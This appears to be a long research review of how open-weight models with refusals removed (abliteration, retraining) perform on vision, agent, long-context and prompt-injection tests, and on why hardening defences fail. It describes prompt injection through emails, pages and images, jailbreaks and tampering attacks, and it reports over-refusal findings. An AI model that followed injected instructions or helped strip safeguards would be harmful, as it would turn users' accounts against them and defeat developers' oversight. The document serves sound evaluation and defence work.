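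Filtering training data may be less reliable for models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a genetic model whose developers had excluded some potentially dangerous data. The study found that retraining might recover some of the abilities the developers had tried to prevent, and that the model contained some relevant information even before retraining.

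Such results don't always show how much a filter achieved. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work on retraining Evo 2 had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. It also describes an alternative to filtering, in which a developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training and removes those weights before publishing the model. The developer can still give trusted users the full version.

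## Experiments with images, long documents and tools

Many recent open-weight models can accept images, take in several books' worth of text at once, or operate other software. These abilities create two dangers. A user can misuse the model, for example by having it send blackmail emails. An outsider can also attack the user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

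In a 2024 test, Llama models with tools completed 18 of 28 harmful tasks before their refusals were removed and 26 afterwards. This is direct evidence that removing refusals makes misuse easier. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether it also makes prompt injection easier.

### What a picture adds to a request

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Its vision encoder converts each picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the request.

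Pictures let users ask about things they can't name, such as a machine part whose function they want to know. A picture can also show details that would take pages to describe, such as the details of a circuit diagram or a building's layout. In a laboratory, a beginner could photograph a cell culture and ask whether the cells look healthy, a judgment that is hard to learn from written instructions.

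A user could misuse the same ability by asking where someone took a photograph of a stranger, or by having the model sort scans of stolen documents. However, tests of vision-language models have mostly measured whether the models refuse, rather than whether their reading of a picture helps anyone complete a dangerous project.

### Refusals of harmful pictures

Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that has learned to refuse harmful text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those refusals carry over to pictures. They used 472 harmful requests to test ten open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

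In one version of the test, the user stated the harmful request in words. In another, the words were neutral, but the picture showed a harmful activity or contained harmful text. GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. The table gives the refusal rates for six of the models.

| Model | Harmful request in words | Neutral request, picture of harmful activity | Neutral request, picture of harmful text |
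|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, reasoning | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

All ten models refused less often when the only harmful content was a picture of an activity. Refusals rose again when the picture contained harmful text, probably because the models respond to that text as if the user had typed it. Refusal training therefore carries over only partly to pictures, to an extent that varies by model.

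These figures probably overstate the gap in refusal rates between text and pictures. Li and colleagues chose requests that models usually refuse in text, which raises the rates in the first column. The judge also recorded only whether a model refused. A model that answered a neutral question about a picture may have given a harmless answer or misread the picture.

Models can also refuse too much. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested models on harmless instructions paired with pictures that contain harmful content. The models often refused outright or produced dangerous content, when they could have safely done the harmless part of the task.

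### Refusals caused by a blank picture

Attaching a blank image to a request can change whether a model refuses it. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 harmless requests that sound risky, with and without a plain white image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the requests without the image and 63% with it. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed.

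A company that hosts a model might add a filter that reacts to attachments, so the researchers also ran open-weight models on their own machines without any filter. Attaching the image raised refusals by 28 to 32 percentage points in Qwen3-VL 8B, so the cause there must be in the model itself. The image had no such effect in three other open-weight models.

On one test set, the blank image reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. However, its size and colour also affected refusals, which suggests that the models were not judging risk sensibly.

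This complicates tests of uncensored vision models. If an original model refuses more often when a request comes with a dangerous-looking picture, part of the increase may come from the presence of a picture rather than its content. A fair test would also include the same request with a blank picture, and would give every version of the request to both the original model and the edited copy.

### The closest evidence on edited vision models

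No published test appears to compare an abliterated vision-language model with its original on harmful pictures. The closest evidence is another experiment by Li and colleagues, who looked for the individual neurons that cause each model to refuse harmful text. A neuron here is one of the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They found 48 to 130 of these refusal neurons per model, or roughly 0.01% of all its neurons.

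They then held these neurons at the values typical of harmless requests. This suppresses refusals only while the model is running, unlike abliteration, a different method whose effect is permanent. The table shows the models' refusal rates before and after.

| Model | Harmful request in words: before | After | Neutral request, harmful picture: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 93.0% | 6.0% | 56.3% | 30.0% |
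| GLM-4.1V 9B, reasoning | 72.5% | 7.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 84.8% | 12.8% | 62.1% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.4% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.3% | 90.3% | 93.4% | 60.7% |
| **Average change, all ten models** | | **−43 points** | | **−20 points** |

The rates for requests in words differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they average eight conditions, most of which included a picture.

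Suppressing refusals of text therefore also weakened refusals of pictures, but less on average. This suggests that an uncensored model made with text alone would probably lose some of its refusals of harmful pictures and keep others. A full abliteration might remove more, because Qwen3.5 9B still refused 90% of the harmful text requests in this experiment, far more than most abliterated models do.

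The researchers also searched for neurons that cause models to refuse pictures and found no more than nine in any model. Switching these off had no consistent effect on refusals of new pictures. They conclude that refusing pictures depends on many parts of the model working together. If so, these refusals may be harder to remove completely with a simple edit. That would make little difference for a model such as GLM-4.1V, which refused only a tenth of the harmful pictures before any edit.

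### How a model operates tools

A language model can only write text, so an AI agent combines the model with software that acts on what it writes. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a mail program or a file reader. The model writes a short plan and then a command in a fixed format. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and writes the next command, and this repeats until it gives a final answer.

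Suppose a user asks an agent to send last month's invoice to a client. The agent lists the files, opens the one that looks right, checks the date, finds the client's address and sends the email. If it opens the wrong file, it may notice the mistake from the result and try again. The simulated network attacks described earlier use the same cycle with more powerful tools.

A useful safety test for agents records whether the agent finished the task as well as whether it refused, because an agent can act by itself but can also fail halfway. The test also has to detect late refusals, since an agent may send two emails before it declines to send a third.

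### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind. The test has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and each task needs two to eight tools. Versions with more or less detailed instructions bring the total to 440. The tools are simulated, so they don't send real emails or transfer real money.

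The main measure, the harm score, gives an agent credit for each part of a task it does correctly. For example, the software checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is about the intended subject. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

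| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

These results are for the original models, without a jailbreak. The open-weight model Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing, so removing its refusals could have made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B, also open-weight, refused 88.3% of the tasks, the most of any model tested.

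Andriushchenko and colleagues then used a jailbreak to test what the models could do when they complied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 85.2% to 16.7%, and its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. Its refusals, rather than a lack of ability, had therefore kept its harm score low. The same is probably true of many open-weight models before editing, although a jailbreak and an edit could affect performance differently.

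AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, and its simulated tools make them even easier. For example, a search for a criminal supplier returns a short list with no dead links or fraudsters. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as proxies for harm. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow a malicious plan in a simple setting, not that the plan would work in the real world.

### Llama agents with their refusals removed

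The most direct test of edited agents is *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024). Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale abliterated Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each original and each edited copy 28 harmful tasks, such as writing a blackmail email or persuading someone not to vote, and 24 harmless ones. The agents could use simulated mail, files and a cryptocurrency wallet, as well as a real web search and a text-based browser.

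| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18 of 28 | 3 | 22 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 26 of 28 | 0 | 19 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 18 of 28 | 7 | 21 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, abliterated | 26 of 28 | 0 | 19 of 24 |

Both original models completed 64% of the harmful tasks, which limited how much the edit could add. Yet the same models refused all 28 tasks when asked about them in an ordinary chat. Lermen and colleagues conclude that refusal training for chat did not carry over well to tool use.

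The researchers gave the models permissive standing instructions, which may have made the original models more willing to comply. Those instructions can't explain the difference between chat and tools, because the researchers used them in both. They may help explain why the 70-billion-parameter model refused only a quarter of these tasks while Llama 3.1 405B refused 88.3% of AgentHarm's, though the two tests also used different tasks.

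Fewer refusals do not account for all of the improvement. The smaller model completed eight more harmful tasks after the edit, but the original had refused only three. Lermen and colleagues looked for refusals only in the agents' final answers, so they may have missed earlier ones. A caption in the paper also states that the original smaller model refused most of the harmful tasks, but the results table lists only three refusals.

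Another weakness is that some tasks had no independent check and counted as complete if the agent reported success. An edited model that reports success more readily would score higher without completing more tasks. Across the two models, the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 43 to 38 out of 48. The edit may have done some damage, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Despite these problems, the test is good evidence that abliterated models can still operate tools. It is much weaker evidence of how today's edited models would perform, since it covers two older models and only 28 short tasks.

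### Reliability over ten steps

Small differences in reliability matter much more for an agent than for a chat model, because one mistake can ruin a long task. If an agent must get all ten steps of a task right, and succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
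| 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task takes ten steps and any error causes failure, an agent that errs at one step in ten fails about two tasks in three, while one that errs at one step in a hundred fails about one in ten.

Refusals lower the completion rate in the same way. Suppose an original agent also has a 5% chance of refusing at each step. If it is otherwise 90% reliable per step, it would complete 21% of its tasks, and removing its refusals would raise this to 35%. For an agent that is 99% reliable per step, the rate would rise from 54% to 90%. Removing refusals therefore adds more percentage points to the completion rate of the more reliable agent.

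Any damage from the edit would reduce the share of tasks completed. If abliteration lowered the second agent's reliability from 99% to 98% per step, it would complete 82% of its tasks instead of 90%. A loss that is barely noticeable in a chat test could matter in a long task, but in this example the edited agent would still do far better than the original.

Real agents don't fit this calculation exactly. They can correct their mistakes, and AgentHarm's tools return error messages that help. A user can also run the whole task again. With a 35% chance per attempt, an agent has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In AgentHarm, under a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 scored 67.4% on average but 90.8% when only the best of five attempts at each task counted. Repetition helps only if a failed attempt has few consequences, so it is more useful for searching through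 files than for sending an email that can alert its victim.

### Later tests of task completion

Tests on more realistic websites have produced lower completion rates. *SafeArena* (2025) gave agents 250 harmful web tasks. The open-weight model Qwen2-VL 72B completed the most, at 26.0%. The study found that refusal training transferred poorly to web tasks, and agents carried out even tasks with openly abusive language, such as posting an abusive forum message.

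SafeArena's 26.0% can't be compared directly with AgentHarm's 82.2%, because AgentHarm gives credit for partly completed tasks. SafeArena also tested original models, so it does not show how much better a copy with its refusals removed would do. Removing refusals will not help an agent that fails because it can't find the right button.

Newer models are more capable, but recent tests of edited ones rarely measure whether they finish their tasks. Anthropic's test of an abliterated GLM-5.3, described earlier, found that the copy always took part in harmful work, but this doesn't show whether it finished that work. Edited agents may also behave differently on tasks that would never trigger a refusal, as Fafuła found with share predictions. A test of completion should therefore give both the original and the edited copy harmful and harmless tasks, and use an independent program to check the results.

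### What a long context window makes possible

A model's context window is the amount of input it can take in at once, measured in tokens. A window of 200,000 tokens holds roughly 150,000 words. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens in early models to a million or more in some recent ones.

A model with a long context window can read a whole mailbox, archive or codebase and connect details that are far apart. For example, it might find that one file accepts text from strangers and that another, hundreds of pages later, runs that text as a command. This could help a security team repair its own software or help a criminal find a way in. A criminal could also use the model to search a stolen mailbox for passwords or embarrassing secrets, which might otherwise take days.

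Long inputs can also make a harmful purpose harder to recognise. A model may refuse a request that states its purpose in one sentence but miss the same purpose when it must be inferred from several distant passages. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests 15 models on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens.

Agents need long context windows even for short requests, because the software adds every command and result to the conversation. An agent that opens 50 web pages may in effect have to reread them all before it writes its next command.

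### How long inputs affect refusals and accuracy

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They used an easy version of the tasks that the models could solve without padding, so any failure with padding probably came from the longer input. The table summarises the results for random tokens placed after the task.

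| Model | Effect on harmless tasks | Effect on refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | success fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | success fell to zero | fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | success fell by 10 points | fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest input tried | stayed very high |

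Accuracy mostly fell as the input grew, but refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others. The paper's abstract gives Grok's refusal rate as about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text describes it as half its original level, which would be about 40%. The paper also reports a DeepSeek result at 200,000 tokens, even though it lists the model's limit as 128,000.

Some of the added refusals may be unrelated to safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than refusal training triggered them, and a model that can no longer follow its task might decline to continue. The researchers also used the models through hosting companies, whose filters could have affected the results.

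The effect of long inputs on refusals matters much less for someone with an uncensored model, because the edit has already removed the refusals. The remaining limit is how accurately the model works. DeepSeek V3.1's results fit this view. Its score on harmful tasks rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens as its refusals fell, while its ability on harmless tasks held up fairly well. But an edited copy might still decline long tasks out of confusion. These are inferences from original models, since nobody appears to have tested an edited copy on long inputs.

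Padding also differs from a real archive. GPT-4.1 nano did better with ordinary prose than with random tokens, so real documents may reduce performance less than these results suggest. But the agents could ignore the padding, while someone searching an archive needs the model to use its contents, which is probably harder.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

The victim of a prompt injection is the person who gives the agent its task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise new emails, and a stranger has sent one containing an instruction to forward the user's private files. The agent receives the user's request and the stranger's email as parts of the same text. If it treats the email as an instruction, it may send the files from the user's account.

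*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, places the hidden instruction in a screenshot, the underlying structure of a web page or a tool's output. A long input gives an attacker more places to hide instructions, and a model that reads images can also follow instructions written in them.

AgentDojo is the most common test of whether injected instructions can divert an agent. It has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 629 cases that include an injected instruction, according to *MELON* (2025), a study of a defence against these attacks. Testers record how often the agent follows the injected instruction and how often it completes the user's task.

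| Study | Original model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% of injections succeeded on the easiest AgentDojo tasks |
| *AutoDojo* (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | under 10% of fixed injections succeeded on AgentDojo |
| *SearchInject* (2026) | Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 mini | no confirmed successes in search results |

Low figures like these can mean that a model is weak rather than secure. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 25% of the users' own tasks while under attack, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the injected ones. The small models in *SearchInject* answered between 38% and 52% of ordinary questions correctly. Stronger models may be better at both recognising injections and carrying them out. *SearchInject* also left 48 unclear judgements unresolved.

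AgentDojo's measure of an agent's usefulness under attack can also be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some injections replace information the agent needs. If the injected text overwrites the details of a bill, the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker.

The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent to decide what to do and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. Unlike a request for a summary, a request such as "deal with this email" gives an agent a plausible reason to follow instructions in the email.

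Later tests have found higher success rates for attacks that hide instructions in pictures. *MELON* reports that attacks through pictures alone diverted GPT-4o only 1% of the time in an earlier test. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which has 306 cases on five web platforms, found success rates of up to 51% against agents that operate a whole computer and up to 100% against agents that operate a browser. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 82% of the time against open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 27B. The tests used different models and attacks, so they do not measure a steady trend, but they show that pictures are a significant route for attacks.

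### Whether removing refusals makes prompt injection easier

All of these injection tests used models with their refusals intact, so any conclusion about uncensored models is an inference, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

Refusal training may stop some prompt injections by accident. If a hidden instruction tells an agent to install malware, the agent may decline because the command is harmful, even if it doesn't notice that the command came from someone other than the user. An uncensored copy would lose that protection. Ko found that one edited model agreed more readily with opposing claims. A general tendency to agree might also make a model more likely to follow injected instructions, but nobody has tested this.

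However, many injected instructions look harmless. Forwarding a document, for example, is an ordinary task that becomes an attack only because the user did not ask for it. To resist such an attack, the agent has to work out whose instructions to follow, which is different from judging whether a request is harmful. Refusal training would not help much with this, so removing it would not make the agent much more vulnerable.

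Developers can train resistance to injected instructions separately from refusal. *SecPO* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6 27B on examples that contain injected instructions, in a conversation format that has a separate place for untrusted material. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow its standing instructions more closely, which reduced successful injections from 4.2% to 0.9% and, with further training, to zero. An edit could therefore remove refusals and leave resistance to injection intact, but the two behaviors might share some components inside the model, as refusal and truthfulness seem to.

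Removing refusals would matter more when a larger share of the attacks are openly harmful. Suppose an agent encounters 100 prompt injections, of which 30 are openly harmful and 70 look harmless. If the original model follows 10% of the openly harmful ones and 40% of the others, 31 attacks succeed, compared with 40 for an edited copy that follows 40% of both kinds. If only five of the 100 were openly harmful, the edited copy would follow just one or two more than the original.

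*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack in which an injected warning can make a cautious agent refuse lawful work. Removing a model's refusals might make it less vulnerable to this attack.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the original model and its edited copy in the same software, with the same tasks and injections, and report results for openly harmful and harmless-looking injections separately. They would need to measure how well each model does the user's task, so that they don't mistake an incapable model for a secure one. They would also have to check the chat template, because a faulty one could weaken resistance to injection even if the edit did not.

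Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to assume that an uncensored agent is at least as easy to hijack as the original model. Its owner also has no hosting company to add protection, and filters can make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo*, one filter stopped all the fixed injections against DeepSeek V4 Pro but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable, because an agent that cannot send email or move money can't be tricked into doing so.

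## What safety evaluations can and cannot show

Safety evaluations measure what one copy of a model does with chosen requests and chosen tools. People who misuse an open-weight model can change the model, the requests and the tools, so a good result does not prove that the model is safe. A high compliance rate also does not prove that the model's help is useful.

### Willingness and ability

To give correct help with a harmful request, a model has to answer the request and get the answer right:

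P(correct help) = P(answers) × P(correct, given that it answers)

Removing refusals mainly makes the model more likely to answer. For example, an edit could raise the compliance rate from 6% to 98%, as in Orr's test, without changing accuracy.

| Accuracy when answering | Correct help before | Correct help after | Extra correct answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 49% | 460 |
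| 2% | 0.12% | 1.96% | about 18 |

The edit makes correct answers about 16 times as common in both cases, but it matters far more when the edited copy is 50% accurate than when it is 2% accurate. At 2%, the copy gives 49 wrong answers for every correct one, so a user who can't tell them apart gains very little.

Low accuracy is less of a barrier when users can check each answer and ask again if it is wrong. With a 1.96% chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts have about an 86% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Repeated attempts are therefore more practical in hacking, where a program may show at once whether an attack has worked and a failed attempt may take seconds, than in laboratory work, where one may take weeks.

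Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured models' willingness and ability separately on a programming task. To get examples for training software that detects flawed code, they asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, to rewrite safe Python programs to include a SQL injection vulnerability, a common flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a database command.

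| Parameters | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the edited copy | Success of the edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | almost none | zero or nearly zero | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 73% on one set of programs, 5% on another | zero or nearly zero | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | zero or nearly zero | 88–97% |

Abliteration greatly affected the largest model, which could do the task but had always refused. It could have almost no effect on the smallest, which had rarely refused and often failed at the task.

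The study by Carleo and colleagues covers one flaw, one programming language and one family of models. They redid any edit that left more than 5% of refusals in a preliminary check, so the low refusal rates partly reflect selection. Two of them checked every program that at least one of three automatic detectors had flagged, but they counted the rest as safe and may have missed some that contained the flaw. Adding a known flaw to a program is also much easier than finding an unknown one, so a 97% success rate on this task does not show that a model is good at hacking.

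### Multiplying results from different tests

The formula works only if compliance and accuracy are measured on the same requests, but Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied compliance with harmful questions by accuracy on harmless ones. They explain that a direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They knew of no such test and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk.

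Multiplying a model's average compliance by its average accuracy can give the wrong rate of correct help, even when both averages are correct. Suppose a model answers every request on one subject and gets 10% right. It refuses every request on a second subject, where it would get 90% right. If the subjects are equally common, it gives correct help with 5% of all requests. But its average compliance and average accuracy are both 50%, so multiplying them gives 25%.

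An edited copy that answered everything would give correct help with 50% of requests, and the multiplication would give the same figure. The estimated rate of correct help would therefore double from 25% to 50%, when the true rate had increased tenfold, from 5% to 50%. Models refuse more on some subjects than others, so this error could occur in practice.

### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

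A prompt test can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer by eliciting one, but it can't prove that no other prompt would do the same. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the worst behaviour found in such a test as a lower bound on the worst that the model can do.

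Statistics can narrow the uncertainty about how often a model gives harmful answers, but only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 300 requests drawn at random from a large collection. If its true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The test is good evidence against rates well above 1%, but a rate of about 1% is still possible.

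If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the failure rate is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers in a million requests.

The rule assumes that trials are independent and that future requests come from the same collection as the test requests. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated questions. Attackers also search for wordings that work rather than choosing requests at random, and they can reuse any they find.

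The limit also applies only to the weights tested. In Orr's test, NVIDIA's Nemotron refused all 110 requests, so the rule puts the upper limit on how often it would answer similar requests at about 2.7%. The edited copy answered all 110, so that limit did not hold for it.

### Tests that alter the model

A tampering test changes a model's weights or internal state and then measures what the model does. Che and colleagues compare such testing to designing a building to carry several times its expected load. For open-weight models, this comparison makes skipping the test seem more excusable than it is, because thousands of people already alter these models, so tampering is a normal part of their use.

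Che and colleagues tested a kind of safeguard called unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress what a model knows about a subject. They used eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B to suppress its knowledge of biology that could be used for weapons. Including one model published by others, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

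The table shows results for four of the methods on the multiple-choice biology questions of the WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy with no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
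| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Testing with prompts alone would have suggested that most of this knowledge was gone. Tampering recovered most of it for every method except TAR, which damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

The recovery was also quick. Every retraining attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

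Tampering tests can also help developers of closed models, because they give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. Retraining also matched or beat prompt attacks that AISI had supplied and kept secret from most of the team on 60 of the 65 models.

The exceptions mean that even a tampering test does not set an upper limit on what a later attack may recover. The experiment also used only versions of one model with 8 billion parameters, and most of it concerned suppressed knowledge rather than refusals. In a smaller experiment with nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, Che and colleagues found that tampering also defeated every refusal-training method tested.

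Developers rarely report safety tests of open-weight models with their safeguards removed. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial retraining before release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta and Alibaba appeared to test only models with their safeguards intact, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations.

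### TamperBench

Tampering tests are hard to compare when each team uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks retrain the model, and one disturbs its internal state while it runs. Two of the retraining attacks use harmless data, to imitate people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result.

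They measured harm with StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that Halloran also used. Its judge scores each response from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the response was. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They counted an attack only if it lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

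This limit excludes edits that stop a model from refusing but also make it incompetent. When the researchers removed the limit and looked only for the highest harm score, one attack reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. The judge still rated the model as very harmful, but it had probably lost much of its ability to help anyone.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised each model's harm score above 0.74. The highest scores for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special protection were between 0.86 and 0.90. Retraining on harmless data also raised harm scores, with little loss of ability. Greater size did not protect Llama 3 70B in a preliminary test of larger models, where one attack brought its score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

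A model's score after tampering doesn't by itself show how much the tampering added. Mistral 7B's chat version had one of the highest scores after tampering, 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 beforehand.

TamperBench comes closer than a compliance test to measuring both whether a model will answer harmful requests and whether it is able to, but it does not establish that the harmful answers are correct. A false answer can be specific and convincing, and a model's general knowledge is only a rough guide to its skill at a dangerous task. The results are strong evidence that refusals in these models do not survive tampering, but weaker evidence about how much the altered models would help an attacker.

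### How specially hardened models fared

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or jailbreaks. The highest harm score for one of them, CRL, was 0.87, almost the same as the ordinary version's 0.88. Another, TAR, lowered the highest score by 0.12, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before the attacks was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

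Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods to each of three models. None of the resulting models both withstood all the attacks and remained useful. Two of the methods reduced the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet these models' average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Hardening did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned it, a method called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3 8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength version of the same attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every model and defence in that comparison. Hardening might therefore protect against careless retraining or an attacker with little suitable data, but not against a determined attacker.

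This may explain why published claims about hardening often don't hold up. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have usually broken the defences within several hundred training steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining a model can therefore remain cheap even after a defence makes it many times harder.

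Hossain said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe. TamperBench tested only defences that protect refusals, so this result does not cover filtering pretraining data.

### Tampering without retraining

None of TamperBench's nine attacks was abliteration, so a model that did well against them might still lose its refusals to a direct edit. In 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested this on defences designed to survive retraining. Harmful requests had succeeded less than 10% of the time against these defences, but the rate rose to between 16% and 97% with abliteration or another method that needs very little computing.

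*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One had received safety training from pretraining onwards, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard against retraining. The paper recommends testing prompts, internal states and weights before release, because protection against one kind of attack does not reliably extend to others.

Some researchers have tried to harden models against abliteration. One method plants a decoy direction, so that an attacker who tries to remove the refusals removes the decoy instead. According to a summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, decoys reduced one abliteration tool's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. But *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on another defence, reports that the rate rose again to 65% when the attacker adapted to the decoy.

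Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, obscured the refusal direction in a different way. This improved the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B. On Gemma 2 9B the score improved by 14.70 points, but the model produced harmful output about as often as it did without the defence, so a test that counted only refusals would have overstated the benefit.

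The evidence for these defences is still limited. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart inside the model, points out that researchers had tested each earlier defence on at most five models and against at most one kind of abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found in November 2026 that removing refusals was not consistently harder in newer releases than in older ones.

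*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. Its defence makes the model give false answers to dangerous requests after they are removed. In the formula, this lowers accuracy instead of willingness. A compliance test would class such a model as fully uncensored, even if its dangerous answers were useless. But a lawful user of an edited copy, such as a security tester, could also receive the false answers and might not notice.

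### What a test before release cannot cover

A developer can test only the model that exists before release, with the methods available at the time. After release, other people can retrain it, compress it or merge it with another model. Casper and colleagues note that pruning (removing some of the weights), compression and merging can impair safeguards, but that researchers had not yet studied them as deliberate attacks on hardened models.

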